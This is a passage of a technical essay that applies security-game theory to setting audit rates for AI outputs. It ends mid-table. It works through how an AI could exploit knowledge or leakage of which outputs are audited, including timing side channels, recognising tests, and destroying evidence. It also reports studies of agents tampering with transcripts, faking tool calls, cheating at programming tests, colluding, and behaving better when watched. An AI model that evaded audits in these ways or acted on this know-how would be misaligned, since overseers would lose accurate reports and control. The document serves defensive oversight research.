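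When there is one attack, the best commitment seems to be an equilibrium policy almost always. Across sets of 1,000 random games with ten targets, fewer than 6% of games were exceptions, even when reviews covered two or three fixed targets. The share fell to zero as the number of permitted combinations grew. It was often much higher with two or three attacks, so the case for treating public and hidden rates alike is weaker when an AI system commits many violations.

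### An AI that may know the rates

The 1-in-11 strategy requires an attacker that can work out the team's best policy on its own. A less sophisticated AI might attack the most valuable target unless it has learned the rates. Suppose that in the running example the AI knows the rates with probability *b* and otherwise puts its violation in a merge.

If the team audits merges at rate *p* and uses the remaining audits on analyses, it audits each analysis with probability (1 − *p*)/4. An analysis is then worth 3 + *p* to the attacker and a merge 10 × (1 − *p*). Once *p* is at least 7/11, or 63.6%, an AI that knows the rates chooses an analysis, so the expected harm is

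*b* × (3 + *p*) + (1 − *b*) × 10 × (1 − *p*).

Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01*b* to the harm from an informed AI and removes 0.1 × (1 − *b*) of the harm from an uninformed one. The two amounts are equal when *b* is 10/11, or about 91%. If *b* is lower, the team should audit every merge and nothing else, and the expected harm is 4*b*. If *b* is higher, the equilibrium rates are best.

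| Chance that the AI knows the rates | Merges only | Equilibrium rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.64 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.64 |
| 91% | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 3.64 |

Auditing only merges can prevent up to 3.64 units of harm, and it adds at most 0.36 if the AI knows the audit rates. The reduction depends on an AI that doesn't know the rates putting its violations into merges. If it chose analyses instead, auditing only merges would always lead to 4 units of harm. The policy reduces harm on average only if more than one violation in 11 goes into a merge, and a team that never audits analyses can't measure that share.

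The bet also tends to get worse over time. If the audits affect training, each penalty makes violations in merges less likely, while violations in analyses are still rewarded. An AI that began by attacking merges will gradually come to behave as though it knew the audit rates.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proposes a similar model in which the attacker sees the policy with some probability. In that model, an attacker that can't see the policy still anticipates it, and the equilibrium audit rates remain an equilibrium choice no matter how likely the attacker is to see them. The case for auditing merges alone therefore depends entirely on the AI making a predictable mistake.

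### An AI that has seen only some of the audits

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr also study attackers who may not see the policy in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (2011). An, Kempe and colleagues objected in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012) that this work allows only perfect observation or none. In their model, the attacker watches the defender's allocation for a fixed number of days, updates a prior belief about the policy, and attacks the target that looks best.

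With one audit a day and the weakest prior they use in their examples, the attacker's estimate of a target's audit rate is

(times seen audited + 1) / (days observed + number of targets).

The coding example shows how this affects the best policy. With three targets and no observations, the AI expects each change to be audited a third of the time, so it attacks the login code. After seeing the login code audited on one day, it estimates an audit rate of 50% for the login code and 25% for each of the other two targets, and it still attacks the login code. After seeing the login code audited on two days, it raises that estimate to 60% and switches to the feature. After any other pair of observations, it keeps attacking the login code.

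The table gives the reviewer's expected loss under four policies.

| Audit rates (login code, feature) | AI has seen one day | AI has seen two days | AI knows the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 78%, 22% | 2.20 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| 71%, 29% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 62.5%, 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Setting aside the third policy, which stays at 2.86 in every column, a different policy does best in each column. Auditing the login code every day prevents all harm from an AI that has seen one day of audits, but it is the worst of the four policies if the AI has seen two.

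More information for the attacker can also help the defender, even in a zero-sum game. In one of An and colleagues' examples, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99, and the defender can protect one of them each day. If the attacker observes one day, it attacks whichever target it didn't see protected, and the defender's lowest expected loss is 0.497. If it observes two days, it often sees each target protected once and then attacks the more valuable one. The defender can therefore protect that target more, which lowers the expected loss to 0.469. An and colleagues warn that such fine-tuned policies could backfire if the defender's estimate of the number of observations is slightly wrong.

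In experiments on random games, the best policy against an attacker with few observations put more protection on the most valuable targets and less on the others. Such an attacker believes protection is spread fairly evenly, so it attacks the valuable targets. As the number of observations grew, the best policy approached the usual equilibrium.

They also measured what the defender loses by misjudging the attacker, with payoffs between −100 and 100.

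| Observations the attacker makes | Defender assumes 1 | Defender assumes 5 | Defender assumes 10 | Defender assumes full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Assuming that the attacker had full knowledge was usually the most harmful mistake, but against an attacker with ten observations, it did less harm than assuming only one. Overestimating the number of observations was generally safer than underestimating it by the same amount.

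These large gains depend partly on the attacker learning slowly. By default, the simulations gave it a strong prior belief that protection was spread evenly over five targets. Even after seeing the same target protected ten days in a row, it would estimate that target's coverage at only about 32%. The defender would gain less against an attacker that learned faster. The comparison also assumed that the defender knew the attacker's prior, which would be hard to establish for an AI model.

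The 2012 model fixes the number of observations in advance. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (2013), An, Brown and colleagues let the attacker decide after each observation whether to attack or observe again. Each observation lowers the attacker's payoff by the same amount but changes its belief by less than the last one did, so the attacker eventually stops observing. If each observation lowered the AI's payoff by 0.5 in the coding example, their bound shows that the AI would watch for at most 17 days. If each lowered it by 0.1, the limit would be 97 days.

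Because the attacker's stopping rule doesn't depend on the defender's true policy, the defender can work out every sequence of observations that would lead to an attack. The defender then chooses the rates that do best on average over those sequences. In tests on random games, this policy did better than both the full-knowledge policy and the one designed for a fixed number of observations. It still did better when the defender overestimated the observation cost by up to 0.2. An and colleagues didn't test underestimates, because the calculations took too long when that cost was low.

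The case where observation is easy matters most for AI. Somebody watching an airport loses time and risks arrest, but an agent that sees reviewers' comments on its own work can observe audits with almost no effort or risk. As the effort and risk approach zero, the attacker's knowledge becomes complete and the defender's best policy returns to the usual equilibrium. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a long-running agent with memory has full knowledge of the audit rates. But a model with fixed weights, no memory and no access to the policy makes no new observations after training, so it may keep acting on the rates it encountered in training even if the team has since changed them.

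### Is it cautious to assume full knowledge?

Kim and colleagues call the assumption that the attacker observes the policy "a conservative design principle". They are right for zero-sum games, where the only drawback is that the team can't take advantage of the AI's ignorance of the policy.

The claim can fail when the reviewer and the AI value targets differently. In the coding example, the best audit rates against a fully informed attacker do badly against an AI that has seen one day of audits, because the AI's mistake hurts both the AI and the reviewer. The cautious choice there is the worst-case policy, which has rates of 71% and 29% and gives the reviewer the same loss in every column of the table.

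Assuming that the AI knows the audit rates is optimistic when the aim is deterrence. In the inspection game, if the audit rate is 21% but the AI believes it is 5%, the AI expects to gain 0.75 from each violation, so it violates every time until experience corrects its belief. A team that relies on deterrence therefore has to teach the AI the rates, either by stating them where the AI will read them or by auditing often enough in training, and then check that violations fall.

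## What changes when the AI can tell which output will be audited?

An AI that knows only the audit rates still risks getting caught with every violation. In the running example, the team audits about 64 of the 100 merges each day, so an AI that knows only this number has a 36% chance of getting a bad merge through. If it also knows which 64 the team has selected, it uses one of the other 36 and succeeds every time. Leakage is information about which outputs were drawn for audit that reaches the AI before it acts, and it can defeat a policy that the team could otherwise safely publish.

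Randomizing no longer helps once the attacker can see each selection before acting. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains why, for a defender who monitors a computer network. A random policy is then worth only the average of what its possible selections would be worth as fixed policies. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the defender might as well use the best fixed selection every time.

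Most leaks are less complete than this. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know the defender's latest move exactly, those who have only a probabilistic belief about it, and those who know nothing. Exact knowledge means the defender's security has failed, perhaps because of an insider. Partial knowledge is probably the more common problem for AI audits, since a check that runs while the AI is working can leave small traces.

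### Partial leakage in the running example

Suppose the AI picks a class of output and then, with probability *L*, sees the draw. If it sees the draw, it waits for an unaudited output in that class. If it doesn't, it takes its chances. In a class with harm *v* and audit rate *p*, a violation is now worth

*v* × (1 − (1 − *L*) × *p*).

At *L* = 0.2, auditing 63.6% of merges protects them only as well as auditing 51% would without leakage. But the formula applies only while some outputs in the class go unaudited, so that the AI can wait for one. If the team audits every merge, the AI gains nothing from seeing the draw.

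The team finds the new rates as before, by making merges and analyses equally attractive. With 100 audits, the rate for merges is (7 − *L*) / (11 × (1 − *L*)), capped at 100%, and the remaining audits go to analyses.

| Chance that the AI sees the draw | Merges | Analyses | Worst-case harm | Worst-case harm at the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 9.1% | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 10% | 69.7% | 7.6% | 3.73 | 4.27 |
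| 20% | 77.3% | 5.7% | 3.82 | 4.91 |
| 30% | 87.0% | 3.2% | 3.91 | 5.55 |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 6.18 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 10.00 |

When *L* is 0.4 or higher, the best policy is to audit every merge and nothing else. Auditing *almost* every merge is much worse, because an AI that always sees the draw can do 10 units of harm with a single unaudited merge.

Leakage adds little harm here because the team's budget happens to cover all the merges. With only 50 audits a day, the worst-case harm would be 5 units without leakage, but an AI that always saw the draw would do 10 units of harm whatever the team did.

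The result also depends on when the AI finds out whether it can see the draw. If it knows this before it picks a class, it can look for an unaudited merge when the draw is visible and rely on the rates otherwise. Auditing every merge is then the best policy once *L* exceeds about 6%. A team that suspects even a small leak should therefore consider auditing everything in its most dangerous class, which in this example adds at most 0.36 to the worst-case harm.

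Deterrence is more fragile, because no penalty, however heavy, deters an AI that can see an output won't be audited. In the inspection game, committing to a 20% audit rate kept the AI compliant at a loss of 0.2 per output. If the AI sees the audit draw 5% of the time, it violates on the 80% of those outputs that won't be audited, or 4% of all outputs. At 20 per missed violation, this adds 0.8 to the loss and brings the total to 1 per output, the same as without commitment.

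### When one audit gives away others

An AI may see whether one output is up for audit and infer something about the rest. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of inference when a single target leaks. In one version of the model, each target has a known probability of leaking. In another, the attacker chooses a target to watch and sometimes sees whether the defender has covered it.

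Their main example has four targets and two resources. For AI outputs, that could be four outputs and two audits, with these payoffs for the auditor (the AI's payoffs are the negatives):

| Output | Audited | Not audited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −2 |
| C | 2 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

Without leakage, the best audit rates are two-thirds for A and B and one-third for C and D, and the auditor's expected payoff is 0 whichever output the AI attacks. If the AI always learns whether the auditor will audit A, the result depends on which outputs the auditor audits together.

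| Lottery | Auditor's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A and B two-thirds of the time, otherwise C and D | −1.33 |
| A mixture of all six pairs, with the same audit rates | −0.89 |
| Always A, plus B 5/9 of the time, C 2/9 and D 2/9 | −0.33 |

With fixed pairs, learning whether A will be audited tells the AI which pair the auditor has chosen. If the auditor is going to audit A, then C and D are safe to attack. Mixing the pairs hides more, since an AI that sees an audit of A still faces a 5/9 chance that the auditor will audit B too. But mixing doesn't protect A. A third of the time, the AI sees that A is unaudited and attacks it, and the auditor loses 2. Under the best lottery, the auditor always audits A, so the leak carries no information, just as when the auditor audited every merge in the running example.

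The auditor therefore needs the probability of auditing each *pair* of outputs together, as well as the audit rates, to find the best lottery. Xu and colleagues set this up as a linear program but prove that a key step in solving it is NP-hard, even in the simplest security game. The step is manageable if only a few targets can leak, because the time it takes roughly doubles with each extra one. They report that ignoring leakage left the defender significantly worse off in their experiments, and that their algorithms did better.

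*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) proposes a remedy that doesn't require knowing which target leaks. The defender keeps its planned rates and uses the highest-entropy lottery that produces them. If a lottery makes selection *s* with probability *θ*(*s*), its entropy is the sum of −*θ*(*s*) × log *θ*(*s*) over all selections. Entropy is high when many selections are possible and none is much more likely than the rest.

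In the earlier example of systematic sampling, which also had two audits for four outputs, an audit of C meant that B would not be audited. The maximum-entropy lottery with the same rates uses all six pairs, and B still has a 14% chance of an audit after the AI sees that C was audited. That is well below B's overall rate of 50%, because an audit of C leaves only one audit for the other three outputs. No lottery with a fixed number of audits can remove this effect completely.

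When there are many outputs, seeing one audit reveals almost nothing about the others. If the team shuffles the 400 analyses and audits the first 36, an AI that sees one of these audits can lower its estimate of the chance that any other analysis is audited only from 9.0% to 8.8%. Shuffling a class whose outputs all have the same audit rate is the maximum-entropy lottery for that number of audits. Systematic sampling from an unshuffled list would be far worse, because it would audit every eleventh analysis and a single sighting would reveal all the others.

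The 2017 paper shows that correlation can cause significant losses, supports its remedy with experiments, and gives algorithms that scale to some practical applications. It leaves other remedies as an open question. Higher entropy can't help with an output whose own audit status has leaked, so a team that knows where its leaks are should still change the audit rates there.

### Destroying the evidence

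An AI that can't avoid an audit might be able to make it fail. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden consider both possibilities in a working paper described in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent takes either an authorized path or an unauthorized one, and can spend effort making the unauthorized one harder to detect.

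More inspection deters some agents, but those that still violate have more reason to hide it. If inspections catch a smaller share of the remaining violators, the auditor can't conclude that the problem has shrunk.

Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't learn what has been selected for audit before it acts, and the provider can set heavy enough penalties.

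Some invented numbers show how much the evidence matters. If a violation gains the agent 1 and the audit rate is 1%, a penalty above 99 deters it. If the evidence survives only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 199. But if the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 0.3 of its payoff, a violation still gains it 0.7, however large the penalty is. The provider then has to make the agent lose more by erasing the evidence or gain less from the violation.

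The model also covers tasks that the agent can't complete legitimately. Suppose an agent gets 1 for completing such a task and 0 for stopping, and the worst penalty for cheating is losing the 1. At a 20% audit rate, cheating is worth 0.8 on average, and it beats stopping at any audit rate below 100%. At the 20% rate, giving the agent more than 0.8 for recognizing that it can't complete the task safely would make stopping the better choice. But too much credit can discourage the agent from attempting tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that a solver trained alone with a reward for declining stopped attempting almost everything.

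These predictions are about agents that respond to incentives as the model assumes. Gans and Holden did not measure failure rates or test any of the controls in a working company.

There is some evidence that agents interfere with records. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites two figures from Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack: at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls. Some agents tried to modify local logs, but these were not the authoritative record. In the paper's own experiments on AI agents that cheat at programming tests, the record of actions was kept where the agents couldn't reach it. This seems a sensible minimum for any audit, since the choice of which outputs to audit hardly matters if the agent can rewrite what the auditor will read.

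### What leakage does to audit statistics

A leak also corrupts what the team learns from its audits. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) considers an auditor who wants to certify how often an AI agent attempts violations. The auditor checks a random share *e* of the agent's sessions and uses the violation rate in that sample to estimate the overall rate. This method works however the agent behaves, as long as it can't tell which sessions the auditor will check.

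Let *a* be the violation rate in audited sessions and *b* the rate in unaudited ones. The auditor's estimate is *a*, but the true rate is *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*. The estimate is therefore too low by

(1 − *e*) × (*b* − *a*).

Zhu and colleagues measure the leak by *D*, the distinguishability of an audit. Take any event that the agent could observe before it acts, and compare how likely the event is with and without an audit. *D* is the largest such difference, so it is 0 when the agent can learn nothing and 1 when it can always tell. The agent's decision to violate depends on what it observes, so *b* − *a* can't be larger than *D*, and the estimate can be too low by at most

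(1 − *e*) × *D*.

If an AI sees the draw with probability *L* and otherwise learns nothing, *D* equals *L*. At *L* = 0.2 and an audit rate of 10%, the estimate could be up to 18 percentage points too low.

Zhu and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which the agent always knew which sessions would be audited. The auditor checked 20% of sessions, and the agent attempted violations in 79.2% of all sessions. The auditor estimated this rate at 0.0%, with an upper confidence limit of 6.1%.

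They also prove that no statistical method can correct this using only the audit results. The same results are consistent with a range of true rates, and the leak determines how wide that range is.

#### Why more audits don't help

An auditor normally reports an upper limit, which is the estimate plus a margin for chance. With few audits, the margin is wide enough to cover the bias. As results accumulate, the margin shrinks towards zero but the bias doesn't, so the limit eventually falls below the true rate.

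Raising the audit rate reduces the bias a little but shrinks the margin faster. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an auditor could expect the limit to fail after about 4,900 sessions when auditing 5% of them, about 1,600 at 20%, and about 1,500 at 50%. If the agent can always tell which sessions will be audited and fully exploits this, the auditor would have to check at least 95% of sessions to keep the bias below five percentage points.

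#### The test on 560 task pairs

To test this with a real model, Zhu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and encounter planted instructions meant to hijack them. They made 560 pairs of user tasks and planted instructions. The planted instructions told the agent to skip the harmful step if it saw an audit notice. The main model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

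The agent carried out the harmful step in 22.1% of pairs without a visible notice and in 14.6% with one. At a 20% audit rate, this difference makes the estimate 6 percentage points too low. The notice fully revealed the audit, so *D* was 1, but the agent used only a small part of the advantage.

Zhu and colleagues then simulated 400 runs, drawing 4,000 sessions for each from the recorded results. The target was for the auditor's upper limit to be at least as high as the violation rate in unaudited sessions in 95% of runs. This happened in 99.3% of runs with silent audits, which show the agent nothing, but in only 0.7% of runs with a visible notice.

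They also ran 4,000 live sessions with each kind of audit. With the notice, the upper limit ended at 19.0%, below the actual rate of 20.5%, but with silent audits it never fell below the actual rate. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis was chosen after the run. The test they had registered beforehand gave only a second-tier verdict at its planned length of 3,000 sessions.

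#### Keeping the draw hidden

The remedy Zhu and colleagues prefer is to audit after the agent has acted, when it can no longer adjust anything. If an audit has to come earlier, it should be silent, so that the agent gets the same response whether or not it is being audited.

Audits are hard to hide. On a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, silent audits changed none of the monitor's decisions or the recorded parts of its responses, but they took extra time. An observer could use that extra time to distinguish audited from unaudited sessions with a *D* of at least 0.99. Delaying the unaudited sessions to match reduced the difference but did not remove it.

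A separate draw for each action closes this gap. The agent can see how long a check took only after it has committed that action, and the old draw doesn't help it predict the next one. However, the auditor now measures violations per action, and an agent can lower that figure by adding harmless actions. If a session has one violation in 10 actions, adding 90 harmless ones lowers the rate from 10% to 1%. Multiplying the rate by the average number of actions per session gives one violation per session in both cases.

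Some audits are visible to the agent, such as those in which the system has to ask a user for approval. In these cases, the system can show the same kind of prompt at a rate that doesn't depend on which sessions are drawn for audit. An agent that holds back whenever it sees a prompt will then do so equally often in audited and unaudited sessions, so the estimate is unbiased again.

Running many copies of the AI gives it another way to detect audits. Even if each session hides its own audit, the audits may slow down a computer that all the sessions share, and the total slowdown includes each session's own contribution. Zhu and colleagues calculate how much this reveals if every session can see the total exactly. With two sessions and a 20% audit rate, *D* is 0.8. With 1,000 sessions and a 10% rate, the formula gives about 0.04. The leak shrinks only with the square root of the number of sessions,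 so closing it fully requires isolating the sessions or delaying the audits.

#### How far the evidence goes

The experiments show that a model will follow an explicit instruction to behave differently when it sees a named notice, but not that models look for signs of an audit on their own. On the 136 pairs that Zhu and colleagues had identified as vulnerable, the notice cut the attack's success rate from 67.6% to 54.4% when the planted text mentioned it. When the text didn't mention it, the rate fell from 83.1% to 75.7%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The result for a real agent that could read the delay was also in the expected direction but not significant.

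The instruction also hurt the attacker. When there was no notice, adding the clause about notices lowered the success rate from 83.1% to 67.6%, a larger drop than the notice itself caused.

A second small model, gpt-4o-mini, showed an effect of similar size. Two others were unsuitable for the test. The sessions were independent, so no agent could learn from one audit how to recognize the next. The timing results come mainly from a monitor the researchers designed. The mathematics doesn't depend on any of this, but the size of the leak in commercial systems is still an open question, as is whether capable models exploit it unprompted.

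### Recognizing a test

There is better evidence that models can suspect a whole situation is a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more candid when told nobody was observing it. They also report that Google's Gemini raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 12 of 20 runs.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is useful to it only if that suspicion is more common in tests than in real work. If a model suspected a test in 60% of tests and 60% of real sessions, its suspicions would carry no information about which sessions were tests, and its *D* would be 0. Counting suspicions only in tests therefore can't show how well a model tells the two apart.

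Detecting an audit is a different problem from detecting a test, though either can make a model behave better when it matters less. A test often has recognizable features, such as invented companies or suspiciously convenient temptations. In an audit of real work, the selected outputs differ from the rest only in whatever the selection process adds. A model could therefore recognize real work with certainty and still be unable to predict whether anyone will audit its next output. Making tests more realistic helps prevent a model from detecting them, but preventing it from detecting audits requires hiding which outputs have been selected.

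A model that recognizes tests can still indirectly make an audit policy worse. If a team estimates the harm or violation rate of each class from tests the model recognizes, the estimates will be too low, and the audit rates based on them will be wrong.

A model that knows it is being watched does not always behave better. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, threatening a review deterred one of the main models tested, whereas a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only marginally. In one condition, telling an agent that its thoughts would be monitored significantly increased collusion. So a model's ability to detect an audit is a poor predictor of how it will respond.

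An AI's uncertainty about tests can also help the overseer. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an overseer who hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. It predicts that some misaligned systems will reveal themselves, and that the uncertainty will make them behave better.

When an AI can't tell tests from real tasks, testing can both catch violations and deter them. Suppose an AI faces one test and then, if it passes, one real task. It gets 0 if it violates in the test, 1 for doing the real task honestly and 3 for violating in the real task. If it could tell the two apart, it would pass the test and then always violate. Since it can't, it has to violate with the same probability *r* in both, and its expected payoff is (1 − *r*) × (1 + 2*r*), which is highest at *r* = 25%. The AI therefore has a 25% chance of failing the test, and if it passes, it violates in the real task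 only 25% of the time. With two such tests before the real task, its best choice is never to violate.

### Auditing after the act

The surest way to keep the AI from learning which outputs will be audited is to draw them at random after it has acted, because a random number that doesn't exist yet can't leak. If the company publishes a fingerprint of its random numbers in advance, the numbers already exist and somebody has to guard them. Using numbers that a public source releases only after the AI has acted would avoid this.

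Waiting to audit until after the AI has acted lets some harm happen first. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organization. Both Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal coding agents after a session ends. OpenAI says that its automated monitor covers about 99.9% of this traffic and that reviews arrive about 30 minutes later. Because the automated monitor covers nearly everything, there is almost no random selection to hide from the AI, although there still is for the much rarer human reviews. But a risk score may arrive after somebody has merged the code.

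If a late audit undoes a share *f* of the harm, a violation is worth *v* × (1 − *f* × *p*). The earlier formula for leakage gives the same value when *f* equals 1 − *L*. In the running example, a late audit that undoes 80% of the harm is as good as a timely one that the AI can foresee one time in five. When the team audits only part of a class, auditing afterwards is better if the share of harm it can undo is greater than the chance that an earlier audit would stay hidden.

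For an action that nobody can undo, *f* is zero. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not be effective for AI agents, and irreversible actions are the clearest case. If an AI deletes a backup, a late audit can still lead to a penalty in training or stop the next deletion, but it can't restore the backup.

A team can avoid the choice by auditing every irreversible action before it takes effect. The AI may know these audits are coming, but it can't wait for an irreversible action that won't be audited. At the 0.8% rate for tool calls in Anthropic's study, about eight of every 1,000 actions would be irreversible. The team could audit those eight first, then use its other 92 audits on actions drawn secretly from the rest after they have taken effect.

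Late audits can also reveal which sessions were selected if their results come back too soon. Suppose the team draws whole sessions, and a reviewer comments on an agent's first action while the session is still running. The agent then knows this session is being audited and can save a violation for another one. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends silent monitoring, which sends findings to human overseers through a channel the agent can't read. It acknowledges that findings the agent never sees can't directly correct its behaviour, and that the controls still have to work if the agent notices the monitoring. One compromise is to step in immediately when an audit confirms a violation but hide audits that find no violation, which also slows the agent's learning of the audit rates.

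## How can the auditor choose a policy without knowing the adversary's payoffs?

Every audit rate so far came from a payoff table whose numbers are estimates. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that a computed strategy can only be as good as the game used to compute it. An auditor who doubts the estimates can look for rates that do tolerably well under many possible payoff tables, or start with rough rates and adjust them based on where violations turn up.

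### What a wrong estimate costs

In the running example, the team believes that a violation in a data analysis does 4 units of harm, so it audits 63.6% of merges and 9.1% of analyses. Suppose the true figure is 8 and the attacker knows it. The attacker now prefers an analysis, and the expected harm is 8 × (1 − 0.091) = 7.27, twice what the team planned for.

Most of this increase would occur even if the team set its audit rates using the correct figure. It would then audit 33.3% of merges and 16.7% of analyses, and the expected harm would be 6.67. The mistaken estimate adds only 0.61 to the expected harm.

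The opposite mistake is much worse. If analyses really do 4 units of harm but the team plans for 8, it audits only a third of the merges, and the attacker can do 6.67 units of harm instead of 3.64. Assuming the worst about one class isn't automatically safe, because with a fixed review budget it takes audits away from another. If the team thinks the true figure is either 4 or 8, planning for 4 gives the lower average harm unless the team is more than 83% sure of 8.

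### Rates that hold over a range

Often nobody can put a probability on each figure, and the team knows only that the harm is between 4 and 8. It could then choose the audit rates that minimize the largest possible harm, which here means planning for 8.

Another option, called minimax regret, is to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is how much more harm the team suffers than it would have if it had known the true figure and chosen the best audit rates for it. The rule therefore ignores harm that the team couldn't have prevented even with that knowledge.

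| Policy | Merges | Analyses | Harm if analyses do 4 | Harm if analyses do 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 4 | 63.6% | 9.1% | 3.64 | 7.27 | 0.61 |
| Minimax regret | 58.6% | 10.4% | 4.14 | 7.17 | 0.51 |
| Smallest worst case | 33.3% | 16.7% | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.03 |

Minimizing the worst case reduces harm by at most 0.61 units compared with planning for 4, and it can increase harm by 3.03. Minimax regret seems the better rule here, though it hardly improves on the original plan. The worst-case rule makes more sense for a team that could survive 6.67 units of harm but not 7.27.

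In this example, the team was unsure of both its own losses and the attacker's gains. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) considers a defender who knows its own losses but can only give a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. For any set of rates, each target has a highest and a lowest possible value to the attacker. The attacker is sure of getting at least the largest of the lowest values, so it might choose any target whose highest value reaches that level. The defender looks for the rates that minimize its worst loss among those targets.

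In the coding example, suppose the auditor's estimate of each of the attacker's gains from an unaudited change could be off by 1 in either direction. At the original audit rates of 62.5% for the login code and 37.5% for the feature, an attacker who values the login code at 9 and the feature at 3 would choose the login code, and the expected loss would be 3.75. If the auditor changes the rates to 69% and 31%, no attacker within that range would choose the login code, and the expected loss is at most 2.76. If the original estimates were right, the new rates raise the expected loss from 2.5 to 2.76.

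If the estimates could be off by more than about 1.4, the ranges are too wide to help. The reviewer may as well use the worst-case rates of 71% and 29%, which limit the loss to 2.86 against any attacker.

Kiekintveld and colleagues find the best rates by guessing a maximum loss, calculating the fewest resources that would keep the loss within it, and repeatedly halving the range of guesses. The running time grows with the square of the number of targets. Their program solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300. In 200 random games, the cautious policies did only slightly worse than the usual equilibrium when the attacker's payoffs were as estimated. In separate tests where the payoffs followed known probability distributions, treating the averages as exact did poorly every time.

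These results are encouraging when errors in the payoff estimates are moderate. But estimates of the harm from AI outputs could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a policy that allows for ranges that wide will be close to the worst-case policy.

### Learning from one attacker's choices

An auditor can infer an attacker's preferences from its choices. Suppose the team in the running example doesn't know what an analysis is worth to the attacker, but can watch where it strikes. The team first audits half the merges and spends the other 50 audits on analyses. If an analysis is worth 8, the attacker strikes an analysis, so the team has put too many audits into merges. The team then audits 25% of merges, and the attacker strikes a merge, so that rate is too low. At 37.5%, the attacker strikes an analysis again. Each trial halves the remaining range, and after ten trials the team knows the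 best rate for merges to within about 0.1 percentage points.

The search is harder with many targets because there are more combinations of rates to try. A 2009 method by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala works out the attacker's payoffs during the search. But the number of trials it needs can grow exponentially with the size of a security game, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) explain in *Commitment Without Regrets*. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* presents a method for which the number of trials grows only polynomially.

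A 2019 method by Peng and colleagues needs on the order of *n*³ trials for *n* targets. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to roughly *n*. For 100 targets, that means about a hundred trials instead of a million, ignoring smaller factors.

The improvement relies on the fact, also used by ORIGAMI, that the defender can find its best policy by lowering the attacker's best payoff. Suppose the attacker strikes target A in a trial. The best policy leaves the attacker no better off than the trial did, so it must protect A at least as heavily as the trial did. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore raise the lower limit on A's protection rate, try rates from the middle of the remaining possibilities, and repeat.

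The method assumes that the attacker's payoffs stay the same and that no target is attractive only within a tiny range of audit rates. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) discusses games in which the methods of Letchford and Peng fail. Real adversaries may also change their behaviour after a success or a failure. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* says earlier models of human attackers ignored this.

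### Learning when the attackers keep changing

Balcan and colleagues let a different attacker appear in every round. The defender knows the *k* possible types of attacker, including their payoffs, but not which will come next. For AI outputs, the types might be a malicious user, an outsider who plants instructions, and a model that training has rewarded for violations.

No policy can be best against every type, so they measure success by regret over *T* rounds:

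regret = (defender's total loss) − (total loss under the best fixed rates in hindsight).

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round approaches zero. The defender may still lose a lot, but it does almost as well as if it had known from the start how often each type would appear and had chosen one set of rates accordingly.

The algorithm first reduces the infinitely many possible policies, each a set of audit rates, to a finite list. Each adversary type switches targets only at certain boundaries, and the loss changes linearly between them, so the best policies lie at or very near a corner where boundaries meet. In each round, the algorithm picks a policy from this list at random, favouring those that have done better in earlier rounds.

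If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, it can calculate how that attacker would have responded to every policy on the list. It can't do this if it sees only which target was attacked, because several types may choose the same target. It then has to set aside some rounds, at random times, for test policies whose results show how common each type is.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows several attackers at once, each with a number of attacks that changes over time. The defender needs to see only its total payoff in each round, but it still has to know the payoffs of every attacker type in advance.

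The table leaves out constant factors. The first two rows also leave out logarithmic factors and the dependence on how precise the answer has to be.

| Method | Attackers | What the defender sees | Trials or regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One, unchanging | Target attacked | *n*³ trials |
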